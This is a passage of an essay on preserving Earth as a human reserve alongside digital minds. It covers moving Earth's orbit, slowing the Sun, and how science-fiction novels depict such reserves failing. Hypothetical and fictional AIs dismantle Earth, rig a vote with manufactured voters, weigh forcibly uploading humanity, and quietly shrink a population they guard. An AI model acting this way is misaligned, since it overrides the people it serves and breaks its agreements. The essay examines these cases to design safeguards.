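*Astronomical engineering* (Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams, 2001) proposes moving the planet instead. An icy body or asteroid more than 100 kilometres across would fall in from far beyond Neptune and pass just in front of Earth, about 3,600 kilometres above the surface. Its gravity would pull Earth forward, giving it a little orbital energy and slightly widening its orbit. The object would then pass Jupiter, regain the energy it had lost, and swing out again for another 6,000 years, so the energy that moved Earth would in effect come from Jupiter.

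About a million passes would move Earth to 1.5 times its present distance from the Sun and lengthen its year to 22 months. In 6.3 billion years, when the Sun will be 2.2 times as bright, Earth would receive as much sunlight there as it does today.

Steering the object would take about 10²³ joules per pass. Spread over 6,000 years, that is an average of half a trillion watts, or about a fortieth of what humanity uses now. Korycansky and his colleagues call the problem "almost alarmingly feasible". But a collision would kill everything on Earth larger than bacteria. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million passes, the chance of a collision on each pass would have to be less than one in 100 million. The passes would also probably strip away the Moon unless some were aimed to bring it along. Earth's new orbit would be almost the same as that of Mars, which might be inhabited by then.

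Whoever steered the object could destroy the reserve with a small change of course. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, suggests a safer method, in which a stream of oxygen from Jupiter would pass Earth at 120,000 tonnes a second for 100 million years. The stream would move Earth to only 1.2 times its present distance from the Sun, and if it hit the planet by mistake, it would do no more harm than a thunderstorm. But the method would need about 16,000 times as much power as humanity uses now, mostly to lift the oxygen out of Jupiter's gravity.

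### Slowing the Sun

Removing material from the Sun would make it burn more slowly, because a lighter star has less pressure in its core. Scoggins and Kipping (2022) calculate in *Lazarus Stars* that removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, or 2% of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, would keep Earth's sunlight steady. They estimate that this would add 6 to 10 billion years to the 10 billion that the Sun spends burning hydrogen in its core.

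Scoggins and Kipping's estimate of the Sun's extra lifetime is probably too optimistic. They used models of ordinary stars, and they acknowledge that a Sun that had lost mass would have a different core from a star that had always had that lower mass. Harry simulated a Sun losing mass at two and a half times their rate, and its core ran out of hydrogen only 400 million years later than it otherwise would. The dimming still kept Earth at a distance where water could be liquid for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. But by the end of the hydrogen-burning stage Earth was getting about a third less sunlight than today, so slower mass loss would suit residents better.

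Scoggins and Kipping put the power needed at between 0.03% and 3% of the Sun's output, depending on the method. Even the lower figure is about six billion times humanity's present power use. Only the owners of a Dyson swarm could supply it, so residents could not realistically do the work themselves.

Those owners, if they are patient digital minds, might also want a longer-lived Sun. Scoggins and Kipping point out that more aggressive removal of its material could turn it into a red dwarf, a small, dim star that burns for trillions of years, and that feeding the stored material back could extend this to perhaps 50 trillion years. Earth would freeze unless someone moved it much closer to the Sun or lit it artificially.

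### Why leaving people alone would not be enough

In many descriptions of a reserve, the digital minds only have to keep out. Under Matolcsi's proposed bargain, for example, an AI would let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, about as long as the planet would stay habitable without help. After that, everyone in the reserve could die even if the digital minds respected its border. To last longer, a reserve needs either a right for residents to do engineering outside the border or a guarantor with a duty to do it for them. Baum and Owe suggest that a reserve might limit space missions, which would make the first option harder.

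If the Sun were the only natural danger to a reserve, the founders could reasonably leave it to their descendants, because that danger is a billion years away. For a reserve to have even a 50% chance of lasting that long, its risk of ending for any other reason, including a change in the guarantor's goals, would have to average less than one in 1.4 billion a year.

Other dangers could arrive much sooner. An asteroid about 10 kilometres wide, like the one that killed the large dinosaurs, hits Earth roughly once every 100 million years, so an unprotected reserve might suffer ten such impacts before the Sun became a serious problem. Smaller asteroids that could destroy a city or a country hit far more often. People can already do something about these, as NASA showed when it changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022, but a rule that confined residents to Earth would take that ability away.

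A nearby exploding star would be harder to survive. Harry describes a proposal to place a cloud of small particles between Earth and the explosion, and argues that astronomers could predict such events well in advance. The prediction claim is plausible for a giant star near the end of its life, but less convincing for a burst from merging neutron stars, like the one that devastates Earth in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, because neutron stars are faint and astronomers would have to find the pair first.

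A passing star might also disturb the planets' orbits. Harry estimates a 1% chance per billion years that one will come within 100 times Earth's distance from the Sun. He suggests moving the Solar System out of the way by firing hydrogen from Jupiter past one of the Sun's poles. This could require more than ten million times humanity's present power use for a million years.

Digital minds in the Solar System would have their own reasons to guard against a passing star, so Earth's residents could probably count on their help. They would have no such reason to stop the Sun from brightening, because a brighter Sun would give their solar collectors more power, and an asteroid heading for Earth would not threaten them. It is therefore most important for the charter to require help with dangers that only Earth faces.

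Such a duty would also give the guarantor the same power over residents that the operator of an artificial lamp would have. Founders could reduce this power by adding a ceiling on sunlight and a maximum risk of impact to the limits on the swarm's effects, and by letting residents run whatever equipment they can. They could also set aside resources in advance. Harry proposes eventually replacing the Sun with fusion reactors that float in Jupiter's atmosphere and beam light to Earth. Using his figure for the fuel's energy content, full daylight would take about 1.3 tonnes of hydrogen and helium a second, and the giant planets hold enough for nine million billion years. Residents would have no claim to that fuel unless the original agreement gave them one.

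### A home that could move

A reserve could instead guarantee people a home, but not necessarily on Earth forever. In Scientific American's *What Will We Do When the Sun Gets Too Hot*, the astronomer Avi Loeb suggests first cooling Earth with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Later, people would move to an enormous artificial habitat that could change its distance from the Sun as the Sun brightened, swelled and finally faded. He also suggests sending copies of Earth's plants and animals to other stars.

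Harry reports that the asteroid belt has enough carbon to build rotating cylindrical habitats with 50 times Earth's land area, and a population spread over many of them could survive the loss of one. He still prefers to maintain Earth, partly because machines can do most of that work, whereas a habitat has to keep people alive in space. He estimates that moving 10 billion people to another star would take about 10³¹ joules. Maintaining Earth for 10 billion years would take about 5,000 times as much energy, though at a much lower rate.

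Harry also worries that settlers around another star might one day return and conquer the people who stayed. This objection is weaker when applied to a reserve, which would have powerful neighbours anyway.

Whether a replacement for Earth would be acceptable depends on what the reserve is for. Loeb argues that over such long periods the species' genetic information matters more than any individual, and a habitat or a distant colony could preserve that information. A replacement would not satisfy Baum and Owe, who see little value in preserving Earth's life without Earth, or residents who cared about particular mountains and coasts. However, erosion and continental drift would have removed most of those mountains and coasts within a billion years.

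The greater danger is that a guarantor would use the replacement clause too early. If allowed to provide "an equivalent home", it might decide in the agreement's second century that a group of comfortable cylindrical space habitats was equivalent, and let its neighbours mine Earth. An agreement could prevent this by allowing replacement only when natural changes were about to make Earth uninhabitable and no reasonable repair would work. The residents should make that decision, after people have lived in the new home for several generations, and nobody who wants Earth's materials should have a say.

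## What happens to such reserves in science fiction?

Baum and Owe write that science fiction explored the ideas behind their Earth-Cosmos Binary before academics did. The earliest examples they know of are Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), Moravec's *Robot* and Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005). But *Robot* is nonfiction, and Moravec had published his plan four years before *Diaspora*. So novelists preceded the ethics journals but not Moravec, who probably influenced some of the novelists. Stross calls the machines that take the planets apart "mind children", the title of Moravec's 1988 book.

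Doctorow and Stross's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) is a comedy about the people who refused to upload. Dan Simmons's *Ilium* (2003) and its sequel *Olympos* (2005) describe a pampered human population that has forgotten how anything works. In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), set far from Earth, biological people and superintelligences share a galaxy for a very long time.

| Story | What protects biological humans | What they get | What happens |
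|---|---|---|---|
| *Diaspora* | Digital citizens who leave them alone | Freedom to live and alter their bodies as they like | Radiation from space ravages Earth |
| *Accelerando* | Nothing on Earth; an AI helps to run a refuge on Saturn | Free necessities for refugees | Machines dismantle Earth |
| *The Rapture of the Nerds* | The tolerance of the digital minds | Sunlight, and juries that can reject new technology | The digital minds consider uploading everyone by force |
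| *Ilium* and *Olympos* | Machines left behind by earlier rulers | An easy life until the age of 100 | The servants stop and the guards attack |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | The laws of physics | Safety from superintelligence, but no advanced AI of their own | The border lasts for ages, then moves |

### Help that people would not accept

In *Diaspora*, most people in the Solar System of 2975 are software. They live in "polises", communities that run on well-protected computers. At least one polis is on Earth, and Kirkus Reviews describes the polises as underground cities. People who keep biological bodies, called "fleshers", live in enclaves on the surface. A reserve with the atmosphere as its border would therefore already contain digital minds.

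The fleshers in *Diaspora* have no common limit on enhancement. According to the Publishers Weekly review of the novel, genetic engineering has left them with communication problems throughout the species. This is a practical argument for a limit like Moravec's. Residents who changed themselves in too many directions might be unable to debate their own future, let alone negotiate with anyone outside.

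Twenty-one years later, an observatory on the Moon detects that two neutron stars are about to collide, millions of years earlier than expected. The radiation will devastate Earth. Two digital citizens, Yatima and Inoshiro, go to the enclave of Atlanta in borrowed robot bodies to warn the fleshers and offer to upload them. Most disbelieve the warning or distrust the offer. In Egan's own summary, some lives are saved but Earth is ravaged. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Egan, Greg* says the disaster destroys the minority who preferred to remain in the flesh.

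Egan's outsiders are honest and kind, and most of the people they try to help still die. Essays about reserves usually ask instead whether the outsiders will be hostile or indifferent. The fleshers are reasonably suspicious, because the evidence comes from a machine's observatory, the event was supposed to be seven million years away, the proposed remedy is the one thing they have always refused, and a digital mind that wanted to empty Earth could tell the same story.

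A reserve could reduce this problem by running its own telescopes and by having people known to both sides regularly cross the border. Yatima and Inoshiro had made friends in Atlanta on a visit 21 years earlier, but that was not enough. It would also help to prepare a rescue that lets people keep their bodies, such as deep shelters stocked for several years. People who stayed on Earth to avoid uploading are the least likely to accept it from a stranger at short notice.

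Some residents might refuse even a shelter, so a charter would need to specify what the guarantor may do then, and whether parents may refuse on behalf of their children. Children will die because of their parents' mistake if the guarantor must always respect a refusal, but allowing it to override refusals in an emergency gives it a reason to declare emergencies.

### When machines do everything

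The residents of Earth in *Ilium* have the long, comfortable retirement that Moravec wanted for people, but not the vote he thought would protect it. Their engineered successors, the post-humans, arranged life on Earth for them and then moved into orbit. Machines cook, clean and stand guard. Almost nobody can read, and people have little idea where places are because they travel by stepping into one booth and out of another. Every 20 years they visit an orbital clinic that makes them young again. At 100 they go up for the last time, believing they will join the post-humans.

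The residents also do not know how many of them there are. The post-humans promised a stable population of a million, but each woman may have only one child, and the real number is about 300,000. That rule halves each generation, so a population of a million would fall to 300,000 in less than two generations, and after about 20 generations one person would be left. A guarantor could close a reserve this way without hurting anyone. Residents who had stopped taking censuses might not notice until it was too late.

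A man named Harman, who has taught himself to read, reaches the orbital clinic with a companion and finds the post-humans there dead. The two men destroy the clinic. On Earth the household machines stop working, and the guards, which people had hardly thought about, begin killing them. In *Olympos* the survivors must learn to hunt, forge metal and defend a wall while under attack.

Simmons's residents had not noticed that their guarantor was gone, because its machines kept serving their meals. This could happen in a real reserve if the guarantor ran everything smoothly and nobody had any reason to contact it. It would help if each district lived without outside machines for a few weeks every year, much as ships' crews practise abandoning ship. Residents would dislike it, but they would find out which skills they had lost while someone could still teach them.

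Keeping a few crafts alive would not be enough. Huw Jones, a Welsh potter and the protagonist of *The Rapture of the Nerds*, has ripped the electric wiring out of his house, weaves his own blankets and cooks on a peat stove. He could feed himself for longer than most of Simmons's characters, but he could not run a hospital, and he can cycle to work safely only because a surveillance network steers the traffic around him.

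Simmons also includes friendly machines called "moravecs", after Hans Moravec, which live around Jupiter and love Shakespeare and Proust. They leave Earth alone for centuries without checking on the people there. They finally set out because of alarming activity on Mars, and by then their help comes very late. Any reserve that relied on machines' goodwill without requiring them to visit would have the same weakness.

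### Outsiders who change their minds

The reserve in *The Rapture of the Nerds* resembles those proposed in essays. About a billion people live on Earth, and those who were unhappy there have emigrated to the cloud of computers that now surrounds the Sun. Its builders made the cloud from dismantled planets and moons, but they let one beam of sunlight through, which follows Earth around its orbit. The digital minds have mostly lost interest in people, but now and then they broadcast designs for wildly disruptive inventions, and somebody on Earth always builds one.

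People have responded with technology juries, in which ordinary citizens decide whether an invention is safe to release. This is more practical than trying to block every signal from space, and it lets people refuse inventions. But a jury can reject only the inventions it hears about, and its members are easy targets. Huw volunteers because he looks forward to rejecting an invention. According to a review by Michigan Public (2012), he instead picks up a strange parasite that political factions would kill for, and becomes humanity's unwilling ambassador to the cloud.

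Huw's supposed allies upload him without his consent so that he can testify before a committee of digital minds, but he never gets to speak. The committee is considering whether to take Earth apart and upload its whole population by force. The most effective witness in favour of the plan is another copy of Huw. The cloud had run about a trillion copies, sorted them by behaviour, and kept the most characteristic of each type. This copy has come to love life as software, and she tells the committee that a billion people are prisoners of their own brains and will be grateful to be freed.

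She thinks she is rescuing people, including people like her former self, and her argument has nothing to do with minerals or sunlight. This weakens the hope that uploads with relatives on Earth would defend the reserve. Some surely would, but others might love their relatives too much to leave them there to age and die. A promise never to harm residents would not stop a mind that sincerely saw uploading as a cure.

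The trillion copies also give a reason to doubt how much an emigrant's testimony could prove. If only one in a billion versions of Huw would argue for forced uploading, a trillion copies would still include about 1,000 who did. Anyone who could make and select copies could find a former resident to support almost any policy. An agreement should therefore let only people living in the reserve give up its protections, however many of their copies outside would do so.

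The committee also encrypts the hearing's proceedings, and the public can read them only by assembling enough computing power to break the code. Breaking a typical record takes a day or two with computers made from a decent-sized asteroid. One character calls this a neat way to measure public interest. The rule applies equally to everyone, but nobody on Earth could read the debate about their own future. A treaty for a reserve would have to guarantee residents a hearing at human speed, with records they could read.

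In *Accelerando*, Earth is lost without any committee having to decide its fate. Companies that have become conscious break up Mercury by the 2050s, and the minds living around the Sun begin to want Earth's silicon and rare elements. Two decades later Earth is still "preserved for now like a picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park". A decade after that, the half-built swarm of computers has darkened the sky and plants are dying for lack of usable light, and by the last chapter Earth is wreckage.

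In Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, a later generation of digital minds takes Earth after an earlier one spared it. The newest generation is less openly hostile to people than its predecessors but much stranger, and nobody can find out what its members want. The refugees call them the Vile Offspring. Stross's minds never promised to keep Earth, but a real promise would face the same problem, because later generations would replace the minds that made it.

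### Voters, refugees and people who leave

As conditions on Earth worsen, Stross's refugees move to cities floating in Saturn's upper atmosphere. All arrivals get free food, water, air, power, clothing and housing. The welcome guide describes the city as a poverty-stricken backwater by its neighbours' standards, though it is richer than any society the newcomers have heard of. It also warns them against signing contracts with anyone in the machines' economy, which humans can fully join only after brain surgery that would end their humanity. Such contracts are foolish but legal. A reserve would do better to make them unenforceable, since a single one might involve a great deal of land.

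The refugees hold an election over whether to flee the Solar System. Amber Macx, who expects the Vile Offspring to destroy everyone who stays, campaigns to leave. The Vile Offspring, meanwhile, keep sending Saturn people they have reconstructed from historical records. Local charities give them bodies, and they can become citizens and vote. The newcomers are bewildered, and many come from centuries before computers existed. By the time of the election, reconstructions and older people from Earth make up about 80% of the population, and the voters reject the evacuation.

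Amber's campaigners suspect that the Vile Offspring rigged the result by adding voters. This would be easy, because the reconstructions arrive at about one a second shortly before the vote. At that rate, if three million people already lived on Saturn, as many newcomers would arrive in five weeks.

Keeping digital minds from voting, the usual advice for protecting human elections, would not have helped on Saturn because the new voters there are biological humans. A reserve would need to control how fast any newcomers gained the vote, including biological humans whom somebody else had manufactured. Amber's side considers keeping the newcomers in storage but decides against it. Amber's people are themselves the less capable minds in that solar system, and their society depends on the principle that such minds deserve consideration.

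After the defeat, those who believe the danger is real prepare to leave without the rest. In *The Rapture of the Nerds* too, people who dislike life on Earth, including Huw's parents, have gone to the cloud. Moravec treats such departures as a benefit in his exit clause, but the novels suggest a disadvantage. The people most likely to leave are the curious and those who understand machines best, so after a few generations a reserve might have hardly anyone who could judge what its neighbours were doing. Emigrants who could return would therefore be valuable to the reserve as well as to their families.

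### A border that nobody has to guard

Coexistence lasts longest in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, because Vinge changes the laws of physics. He divides the galaxy into zones, and in the Slow Zone, which contains Earth, nothing travels faster than light and no machine can think much better than a person. Faster travel and smarter machines become possible farther out, and superintelligences called Powers live beyond the galaxy's outer edge. A Power that entered the Slow Zone would lose the intelligence that makes it dangerous, so biological people there are safe without a treaty. However, they have to cross space slowly and invent everything themselves.

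People in the region between are less fortunate. Human researchers there wake an ancient Power that enjoys dominating simpler minds, and it begins to take over whole civilisations. The heroes stop it with a device that pushes the Slow Zone outward, which shows that even a border set by physics can be moved. This traps the Power, but it also strands countless innocent people whose ships and computers no longer work.

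A reader commenting on *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, an online essay about Stross's novel, points out that Vinge designed his universe so that superintelligences gain nothing by trying to take everything. Nobody has found zones like Vinge's in our universe, so his example offers no design for a reserve, but it does show how much a reserve's guarantor would have to do.

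*Diaspora* depicts a more ordinary lasting peace. Its digital citizens and fleshers live side by side for centuries before the radiation arrives, because most citizens would rather explore mathematics and virtual worlds than acquire land. Optimists such as Schmidhuber and Bardi hope for this outcome, and it works in the novel because Egan included no powerful faction that wants unlimited resources.

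### What stories cannot show

Most of these reserves fail or come close to failing, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how often real ones would. A novel about people living contentedly and safely for 10,000 years would be hard to sell, so authors choose disasters that serve the plot. The radiation in *Diaspora* gives the digital citizens a reason to search the galaxy for its cause, and the rest of the book follows that search.

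Science fiction can also keep humans alive for the convenience of the story. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* recommends Stross's novel as a detailed picture of a world in which no single AI takes control, but doubts that so many humans would survive. It notes that Stross had no particular political outcome to promote, but that his wish to write a story people could follow was also a source of bias. In the novel, humans find refuge around a dim star more than ten light years from the ruins of Earth. They are safe there because superintelligences hate to leave the crowded centre, where minds trade and change so fast that anyone who travels falls hopelessly behind.

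Readers of the essay found this hard to believe. One argued that even very impatient minds could profit from distant stars through a chain of contracts, each payable slightly later than the last. The essay's author asked why nobody would rather rule a new star system than live in the slums of the old one. If either objection is right, the refuge exists mainly because the plot needed a setting for the last chapter.

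Stross replied that the book is much less optimistic than the essay suggests. He wrote that most of humanity is dead by the eighth of the book's nine chapters, and that the "survivors" at the end are simulations running inside Aineko. Aineko is an AI that looks like a cat, narrates the story and is not benevolent. Many readers miss this, and so do the characters. Likewise, if people inside a reserve were content, that would be poor evidence that the reserve was what it seemed.

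Agreement between novels and essays is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers were not working independently. In AFP's *Sci-fi writer Charles Stross’ dark take on Silicon Valley ‘religion’*, an interview given 20 years after *Accelerando*, Stross says one of his inspirations was the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed self-improving AI and the colonisation of space. He believes Kurzweil took material for his forecasts from the same discussions. If a novelist and a forecaster both expect machines to dismantle Mercury, they may have taken the idea from the same source.

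A story can still expose a gap in a proposal, because one coherent example is enough to show that the terms do not cover a case. The Binary, for instance, has no rule for residents who refuse a rescue, and this gap exists however rarely neutron stars collide nearby. The novelists do not claim to know how much weight each gap deserves. Stross described himself to AFP as "an entertainer". One of his current projects is set in a far future where people fight holy wars over who will make the rules in an unbuilt digital heaven.
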